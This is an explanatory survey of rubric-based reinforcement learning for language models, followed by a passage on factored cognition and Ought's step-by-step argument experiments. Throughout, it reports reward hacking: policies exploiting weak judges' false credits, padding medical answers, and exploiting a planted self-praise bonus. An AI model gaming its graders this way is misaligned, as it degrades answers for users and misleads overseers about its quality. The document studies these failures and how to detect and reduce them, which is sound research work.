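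Many medical criteria come from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. One criterion rewards advice to see a healthcare professional, and another subtracts points for listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. These penalties can push a score below zero. In tests reported in *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), one search model averaged −13 out of a possible 100.

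HealthBench also has consensus criteria, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one of these might test whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in the text.

### Gains over a single score

The case for training on such lists is strongest for requests with many requirements. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter model write a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. They showed the model answers of varying quality, then had it list the ways an answer could fail and rate each item's importance from 0 to 100.

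The same large model scored two answers to each request on every checklist item, from 0 to 100. It scored each item 25 times, and the program averaged the scores. If code could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the program averaged the code's result with the judge's score. The answer with the higher weighted average across all items counted as better. A seven-billion-parameter model then learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. This is simpler than GRPO because the model doesn't write new answers during training.

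The table compares checklists with two sources of overall scores. Skywork is a holistic reward model. The first three benchmarks test detailed instructions, and the last two measure win rates in ordinary conversation.

| Source of the training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
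| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| 72B judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B judge, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved every result. Skywork did much better than the checklist on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard, so the paper's title is too general. The last two rows are the fairest test of splitting the judgment into parts, because both used the same judge with nearly the same prompt. Training on the judge's scores without a checklist made the policy worse on all five benchmarks, slightly on some and clearly on others.

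One example suggests why. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of words from several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

On RewardBench, Skywork was nevertheless better than the checklist at predicting which of two answers people prefer. This supports the warning by Liu and colleagues that accuracy on such pairs may not show how useful a reward is for training.

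Viswanathan and colleagues also found an early sign of reward hacking. Some policies learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers added a maximum-weight item to every checklist, requiring answers to address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone.

Rezaei and colleagues used GRPO to compare training on rubrics with training on overall scores. Rubrics written by people raised a small model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 30.0% to 46.4%, while a single overall score from a judge raised it to 42.2%. But after a correction for length, the rubric-trained model's win rate was 28.0%, almost the same as the 28.2% before training, so much of the apparent improvement may have come from longer answers.

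### Credit that stronger judges reject

A policy can earn more reward by writing better answers or by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these effects by grading the same answers twice. They trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on either about 12,500 medical questions or about 19,800 science questions, using criteria from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. For each subject, they trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

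Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded the answers against the same criteria but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit and calculated the share of that credit, by weight, that all three models rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
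| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

With the strong judge, the share did not trend upward. With the weak judge, the panel found that most of what the policy was learning to get credit for late in training was not in its answers. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in medicine. These figures may be too low, since a credit counted as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

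HealthBench scores, which came from a different judge, support this. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

The two judges look fairly similar on a fixed set of answers. Against medical experts' grades, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 out of 100 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, about the same as the three panel models. This small difference in accuracy became a large difference in training because optimization kept pushing the policy toward answers that the judge would wrongly accept.

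GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted them into groups. In 36% of cases, the judge passed a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. For example, an answer might give a dose but not the time limit that the criterion also requires. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or didn't explain as required. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of a specific claim.

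The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds occurred in almost the same proportions. Splitting the criteria further could prevent some of them, because a criterion that joins two requirements with "and" still has the judge assess both together.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether judges need to see the required content to give credit. They had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the criterion from 1,000 answers that had earned credit, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of the cases it had originally credited, and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. In one example, a criterion required the model to ask where a heart patient lived. The judge gave credit even though the model only noted that guidelines differ between regions.

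One such mistake can make training reinforce an answer it should discourage. Suppose answer C about warfarin mentioned a pharmacist but never told the person to ask one. If it wrongly gets credit for telling them to, its advantage is +0.51. With the correct grade, its reward falls to 0.45 and its advantage to −0.58, so training would discourage it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to the reward for any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit this bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exploitation generally started sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature. On HealthBench, ordinary rubric training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training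 with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

A developer who watches only the training reward won't know when to stop, because a weak judge's scores can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no other judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric:

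gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)]

The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

### Criteria that reward adding things

A better judge solves only part of the problem. After the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained policy with the untrained one on 500 prompts. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

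| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that the rubric put little weight on being correct or avoiding undesirable content. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to correctness or avoidance. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

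The policy satisfied 26% of the criteria for safety disclaimers before training and 60% afterwards, but the panel rated its answers slightly less safe.

A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading, repetitive or off topic. The policy could add ten paragraphs about knee exercises to its answer to the warfarin question and lose no points. Each paragraph might be harmless by itself, but together they could make the warning about bleeding hard to find. FActScore has the opposite weakness, since it favours short answers.

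Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation rests on correlations. Answer length, false claims and criteria for including things increased together, but the researchers didn't change the balance of the criteria to see whether answers would improve. They trained each setup only once, and all the judges were models. They also tested the trained policy on questions from HealthBench, which gives 22.5% of its criteria weight to being correct or avoiding things. Its criteria showed a milder version of the same conflict.

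The comparison without a rubric was also only partly holistic. The judges had instructions to score the five qualities in the table before giving an overall score, and to pay special attention to factual correctness. A judge with different instructions might have given less weight to padding.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both the finding and this concern in *Eat Your Precision*. They repeated the medical training with a different judge and compared the results using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions. The policy trained on an ordinary rubric reward beat the untrained model on only 3.1% of prompts. But the choice of instructions could reverse a verdict. Another of their policies beat the untrained model on 20.7% of prompts with Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and on 88.6% with instructions from Rezaei and colleagues.

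This may partly explain why some studies find large gains from rubric training and others find losses. It doesn't account for the extra false claims, and Ryu and colleagues didn't report how the ordinary rubric reward performed with the second prompt.

### Revising the criteria during training

A rubric could be updated during training to catch faults that the policy develops and a fixed rubric misses. At every training step, Rezaei and colleagues compare eight pairs of answers to each question, with one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to the rubric before the program calculates the reward.

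They also prove a limit on the harm from missing criteria. If the true value of an answer is a weighted sum of everything that matters, the policy update differs from the ideal one by at most

S × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where S measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Finding more of the missing criteria lowers this limit. The proof doesn't cover new criteria that are wrong.

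An example from Rezaei and colleagues shows the risk of adding wrong criteria. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds an irrelevant fact about solubility and another adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, but both get full marks. Rezaei and colleagues want a new criterion to reward the claim that the reaction is specific. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so that criterion would train the policy to make a false claim.

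Still, the method did better than fixed human-written criteria in the paper's tests. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, and from 28.0% to 30.4% after correcting for length. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

It helped much less when Ryu and colleagues tried it with RubricHub's medical criteria. The policy beat the untrained model on 10.6% of prompts, compared with 3.1% with the fixed rubric, and its answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

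Shao and colleagues use changing rubrics to train an AI agent that searches the web and writes research reports. A language model writes the initial criteria from search results, then adds more after reading each group of reports. Positive criteria reward useful information the agent has found, and negative ones penalize bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. The program drops any added criterion that gives all the reports the same score, since GRPO can't use it to compare them, and keeps the ones whose scores vary most.

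Using only the initial criteria lowered the average score across three benchmarks by up to two points, and the gap widened as training continued. This effect is modest compared with that of the complete training process, which included the initial criteria and added 11.7 points on average across four benchmarks.

Fan and Yoon's method keeps the requirements but revises their wording and weights. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a revision only if the judge then agrees more closely with stronger models on separate answers. It also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outranking a vital one. During training, each criterion's score is the lowest of three grades, which measure whether the answer satisfies the criterion, contains the required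 content and has supporting evidence.

A four-billion-parameter model scored 13.0 for accuracy on the hardest HealthBench questions with this method, compared with 10.6 using GRPO and a fixed judge. When Fan and Yoon restarted training with the final rubric, the model scored only 9.0, barely above its 8.8 before training. They take this as a sign that the criteria need to change as the policy's mistakes change. However, they ran each setup only once, and training with another algorithm, Dr. GRPO, gave a score of 13.3.

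Another approach, which takes fewer resources, leaves the criteria unchanged and varies which ones count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer to a question. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore doesn't earn a reward every time. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, a stronger judge's score for an eight-billion-parameter policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points without the method. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

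None of these methods penalizes every unnecessary sentence. Ryu and colleagues do this by combining the share of the rubric that an answer covers with the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary. They use the same precision-and-recall formula that Wei and colleagues used for factual claims. To judge necessity, a language model matches sentences to criteria, and one unit of credit for each criterion is divided among the sentences that match it. If four sentences all warn about bleeding, each gets a quarter of the credit. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the model sets for that answer.

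The table shows the results for medicine, including two alternatives. One adds two general criteria, correctness and necessity, to the rubric. The other replaces the rubric score with a single verdict on whether the new answer is better than the untrained policy's.

| Reward | Rubric covered | Wins against untrained policy | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
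| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric and sentence checks | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |
| One overall verdict | 27.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |

Adding "don't pad the answer" to the checklist barely helped, but checking every sentence did. Training on a single verdict produced almost as many wins as the sentence checks, but it had an advantage because its reward and the count of wins both came from comparisons with the untrained policy. The policy trained on sentence checks covered five percentage points more of the rubric at about the same length.

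## The same criteria combined in different ways

A policy may pad its answers because of what the rubric omits or because of how the reward combines the rubric's criteria. Distinguishing these causes requires training several policies on the same criteria and changing only the rule that combines them.

### One score for the whole list

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways to combine criteria. *Explicit aggregation* is a weighted sum of separate verdicts, as in the warfarin example. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the answer and the whole list of criteria, then gives one holistic score from 1 to 10. Each criterion has a label, such as "essential" or "optional", but nobody has to turn the labels into numbers.

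Gunjal and colleagues trained one seven-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall on HealthBench and GPQA. The summed reward did worse on HealthBench even though HealthBench also scores answers by adding up points. They concluded that fixed sums give more control but can be brittle.

A separate HealthBench experiment tested how much a rubric helps a judge who gives a single score. A model trained without a rubric scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric that a model had written from a reference answer raised it to 35.9%. A rubric written without a reference answer gave only 32.0%, so much of a good rubric's value came from the expert knowledge behind it. The labels seem to have mattered less, since removing them changed the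 score from 37.2% to 38.8% in another test.

### Why cheap criteria win

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses two scores to measure how a summed reward affects answers. *Coverage* is the ordinary HealthBench score, which uses the same kind of criteria as training. *Appropriateness* is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded answers on both, and it agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65), though less well on complex answers.

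Training a four-billion-parameter model on summed medical rubric scores raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, averaged over three runs, but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, including one that requires a clear emergency referral.

The paper's explanation is that a sum rewards each criterion according to its share of the total weight, however hard the criterion is to meet. If a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care earns a thirtieth of the reward, and so does a reminder to drink fluids. A model can easily add the reminder, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that it may not be capable of. It can therefore make up the reward lost on a wrong decision by adding a few reminders.

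The researchers tested this explanation before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the summed reward on a 100-point scale. Naming an item from the checklist without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a risky, unnecessary test changed it by 0.3. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the last two edits made no clear difference.

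### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric, the paper's alternative, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In an urgent medical case, these might be ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group counts only if the answer complies with everything in it:

R = (W₁S₁ + … + W_KS_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K)

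Here S_k is 1 if the answer complies with every criterion in group k and 0 otherwise, and W_k is the total weight of those criteria, ignoring minus signs. Complying with a penalty criterion means avoiding what it describes.

The warfarin rubric could have three groups. "Avoiding harm" would contain the warning about bleeding and the penalty for telling the person to stop taking warfarin, for a total weight of 10 + 8 = 18. "Getting help" would contain the advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist and the signs of bleeding, for a total weight of 8. "Pain relief" would contain only the paracetamol criterion, with a weight of 4.

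| Answer | Groups that hold | Grouped reward | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: warning, pharmacist, signs of bleeding | Avoiding harm, getting help | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| B: the same as A, plus "stop taking warfarin" | Getting help | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| C: warning, pharmacist | Avoiding harm | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| D: warning only | Avoiding harm | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Unlike the sum, the grouped rule puts the dangerous answer B far behind D, but it no longer gives C any credit for mentioning a pharmacist. The result also depends on how the criteria are grouped. If the criterion about advising the user to ask a pharmacist were moved to "avoiding harm", B would outscore D by 0.10 to 0.

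Grouping also changes how much the policy gains from improving on one criterion. If pᵢ is the chance that an answer complies with criterion i, and these chances are independent, the gain in expected reward is

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (W_k / total weight) × (product of pⱼ for the other criteria in the group)

With 32 equally weighted criteria in four groups of eight, a policy that goes from never meeting a criterion to always meeting it gains 3.1 points out of 100 under a sum. Under the grouped rule, the gain depends on how often the policy meets the other seven criteria in the group. It is only 0.2 points if the policy meets each of them half the time, but 17.5 points if it meets each of them 95% of the time.

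In practice, no program multiplies the separate verdicts. The judge reads a paragraph describing each group and gives one verdict per group, so each verdict is a small holistic judgment. Each paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, which names something that makes the answer fail that group, whatever else the answer contains.

One rubric is for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned the rubric's 32 criteria into four groups, with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. The first group is about recognizing an emergency, and an answer fails it by presenting the situation as non-urgent. But the points from each group are still added up, so an answer that fails the emergency group and passes the other three would earn 174 of the 233 points, or about 75%.

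In the edit test, naming an item no longer raised the reward when the unchanged criteria were grouped (−0.3 points). Under ProRubric, which includes failure clauses, adding the unnecessary test lowered the reward by 5.8 points, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2. The grouped reward therefore discourages additions more than it discourages removing the key advice, perhaps because an answer that already fails a group cannot lose more points in that group.

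### What restored appropriateness

To find out what caused the fall, the researchers changed one part of the training at a time. The table shows averages over three runs of the four-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Summed criteria, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Summed criteria, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
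| Unchanged criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Unchanged criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of the 28.1-point loss. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving no weight to duplicates and formatting didn't help either. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%.

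ProRubric did no better on appropriateness than the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues had already tried. With an eight-billion-parameter model, implicit aggregation scored slightly higher (47.6 against 45.8). Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as requiring every criterion (36.3). In all the successful rules, no criterion earns a separate reward.

Putting all the criteria in one group gave an appropriateness score of 36.9 but lowered coverage to 33.5. With this grouping, all eight answers to a question received the same reward in about two-thirds of cases, so GRPO had no reward differences to learn from in those cases.

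ProRubric's policy still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Extra material can still earn reward because the groups' scores are added together. Two judge models compared answers without seeing a rubric, and they disagreed about whether this policy was an improvement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it to the untrained model in about two-thirds of the pairs where it gave a clear verdict, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

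A simpler method did better on these medical measures. It trains the model to imitate published answers, each of which scored highest on its rubric among six candidates. This raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same coverage as ProRubric. Choosing among six finished answers gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a rubric than hundreds of rounds of training against it. But imitation lowered the four-billion-parameter model's score on medical exam questions by 5.7 points and the larger model's score on GPQA by 12 points.

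### What missing criteria explain

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed a similar decline on rubrics that don't adequately cover correctness and padding. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, also blame incomplete criteria. In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks under any rule for combining criteria.

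Their method looks for such gaps before training. One model writes a bad answer that satisfies the whole rubric, another confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer fails. This repeats for up to seven rounds. With the repaired rubrics, a judge picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model had written directly. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, although the reward was still an equally weighted sum.

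*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also has evidence for this explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness under the sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as large a gain as grouping the original criteria had produced. It rose to 43.1 with ProRubric and to 44.1 with one score for the whole list. Some of this gain was to be expected, because the new criterion closely resembles what the consensus criteria test. The new criterion also had as much weight as an average ProRubric group, which may be why it helped more than the two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added.

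Missing criteria explain why a needless test didn't lower the summed score and why an answer can place Paris in Asia without penalty, but not why identically worded criteria led to an appropriateness score of 26.0 when added up and 36.7 when judged together. ProRubric both judges criteria together and adds to them, because a failure clause can forbid something that no original criterion mentioned. Removing most of these clauses lowered its appropriateness score by 2.3 points.

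The balance between the two causes varies by subject. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers to 200 prompts per subject on four general criteria, such as leaving out unhelpful material. The first two columns of figures show how training changed those scores. The last two show how much an edit to an answer from before training raised the summed reward.

| Subject | Summed criteria | ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance |
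|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

On writing tasks, answers improved under the sum instead of collapsing. In dialogue, the marks fell only moderately, and both judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained policy more often than the untrained one. Incentives alone don't predict this pattern, because extra material earned nearly as much in writing as in medicine. The paper doesn't explain the writing result.

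In science, grouping the unchanged criteria or scoring the whole list at once recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The wording therefore seems to have mattered more than the rule for combining the criteria. The science rubrics averaged only 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 elsewhere, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's length.

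Users sometimes want broad coverage. On ResearchQA, a test of questions about academic research, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the sum scored 62.9, partly because ProRubric's policy left out niche methods that the sum's policy listed.

### How strict the rule should be

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion suits explicit instructions better than it suits advice. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, to follow requests with many requirements. Its benchmark score rose from 51.4 to 58.1 when only answers that met every criterion were rewarded, and to 53.6 when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. The stricter reward had an advantage because the benchmark also counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion.

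The strict reward wasn't better everywhere. On instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, it scored 56.4 and the fractional reward scored 64.4. For a half-and-half mixture, He and colleagues report an overall score of 55.7, which would put it between the overall scores of the other two, but its three category scores average only 52.8.

A strict rule can be worse than a plain sum if the judge makes mistakes. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, studied criteria that depend on others. Credit for using evidence, for example, should shrink if the facts are wrong. A hard gate removes that credit completely when the judge marks the facts wrong, so one bad verdict can wipe out several good ones. Their softer rule multiplies the credit by

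q + (1 − q) × λ

where q is the estimated chance that the prerequisite holds and λ is the share of credit to keep if it doesn't. Suppose the evidence scores 0.9, the facts have a 20% chance of being right, and λ is 0.2. The evidence then earns 0.9 × 0.36, or about 0.32. A sum would count the full 0.9, and a hard gate would count nothing.

Preventing a high score on one criterion from making up for a low score on another doesn't by itself guarantee a better policy. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 on a set of HealthBench questions with the sum, 54.6 with the hard gate and 62.9 with the soft rule. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) describes another gate, used in a reward for reasoning steps. A step that scored below 0.5 for logic or factual accuracy earned only the lower of those two scores. This gate made no measurable difference in training.

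Giving every criterion equal influence can make rankings less accurate. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tests this by rescaling a judge's scores so that meeting any criterion raises the total by the same amount on average. The share of answer groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the rescaling used the correct labels. One reason is that when the judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones on a criterion, rescaling has to magnify its scores on that criterion, including their random errors. Limiting how far any one criterion can separate two answers worked better.

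*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) instead uses a model from educational testing. The model treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality, and gives more influence to criteria that distinguish better answers from worse ones. Training with it gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO on hard medical and science criteria. The model assumes that meeting any criterion indicates higher overall quality, which is doubtful for a criterion that a policy has learned to satisfy with padding.

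### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, the method from Yang, Guo and colleagues, instead spreads the influence by removing random criteria at each training step. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade its answers to new questions. The table shows Sonnet's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

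| Criteria removed | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

The largest gain in medicine was 3.0 points, with a four-billion-parameter model. The larger model performed slightly worse with 60% of the medical criteria removed than with none removed. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most scored 27.0, also worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

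Dropout barely changed the best score each policy reached during training. In medicine, the peak was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria removed. A developer who could regularly check the policy with a stronger judge might therefore do about as well by stopping training early instead of using dropout.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because if two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together improved the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

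Unlike ProRubric, dropout doesn't change the average incentive. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, removing a fraction f of the criteria at random multiplies each answer's expected advantage by 1 − f, and the rescaling then cancels that factor. Dropout therefore only adds noise, which is largest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. On average, a reminder to drink fluids still earns as much relative to the other criteria as it would without dropout. Sonnet, a stronger judge, also graded against rubrics, so its higher scores show that it judged more criteria to be met, but not that the policy stopped burying the important advice.

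## People checking arguments one step at a time

A rubric works only if somebody knows what a good answer should contain. Overseers may not know this when an AI system gives a long argument in a field they don't understand. One possible solution is to divide the argument into steps so small that people can check each one without understanding the rest.

Checking arguments one step at a time depends on the *factored cognition hypothesis*, which holds that people can build hard judgments out of small ones, even if each person sees very little of the context. The research organization Ought spent several years on this idea, and its *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. Somebody has 15 minutes to answer a question but can give up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also gets 15 minutes, but runs so fast that its reply arrives immediately. If each copy calls on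 100 more, and each of those calls on another 100, over a million copies contribute to the answer, and none of them works for longer than 15 minutes.

Developers could collect many examples of people doing such short tasks, train a model to imitate them, and run many copies of it together. If the hypothesis is true, the copies could check work that is too hard for any one person, and people could still read and understand each step. Two groups tested parts of this idea in experiments published in 2020, using people in place of the AI.

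### Arguments about film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% confident was true or was false. Either way, the expert built an argument that the claim was true. In the longest version, a few sub-claims supported the main claim, and short quotations from the review supported each sub-claim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

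The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim with its sub-claims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw one sub-claim with its quotations and estimated how likely that sub-claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 of these argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

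A program took a chosen percentile of the judgments on each step, then accepted the main claim only if every step scored above a threshold. Suppose four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile is 17.5%, so with a threshold of 50%, the step fails and the program doesn't accept the main claim.

People who saw only the main claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 claims right. The table compares this with the results for people who saw evidence. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the program accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims it classified correctly.

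| What the judges saw | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step of a two-level argument | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| One step of a two-level argument | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| One step of a two-level argument | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

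Ought chose the settings in the first three rows after seeing the results, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. This can make the results look better than they are. In the first row, judges with no evidence got perfect precision because the program accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

The fourth row uses settings that someone might reasonably have picked in advance. With them, the method classified 29 of the 49 claims correctly, while rejecting every claim would have got 25 right. That difference could easily be due to chance. Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some good arguments from bad ones but was brittle, even for arguments with at most five steps.

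One reason is that the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. That may be why the 1st percentile worked best, since it is close to the most sceptical judge's estimate. One doubtful judge could therefore get a claim rejected, much as one critical reading could get a proof rejected under pessimistic verification.

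The experiment didn't test whether splitting an argument works better than reading it whole, because no judge saw a whole two-level argument. The nearest comparison is with the one-level version, where each judge saw the claim and all its quotations together. Accuracy was 0.65 in the one-level version and 0.69 in the two-level version, and Ought didn't find a clear difference between them.

### Sub-claims that seem to be enough

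Ought then looked at the mistakes made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims the program had accepted, although its precision and accuracy figures imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One of these claims was about a film that China had banned. It said the reviewer was glad that the film's political statement had spread around the world despite the ban. The argument had four sub-claims, shortened here:

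1. The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasizes the film's criticism of Chinese communism.
3. The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

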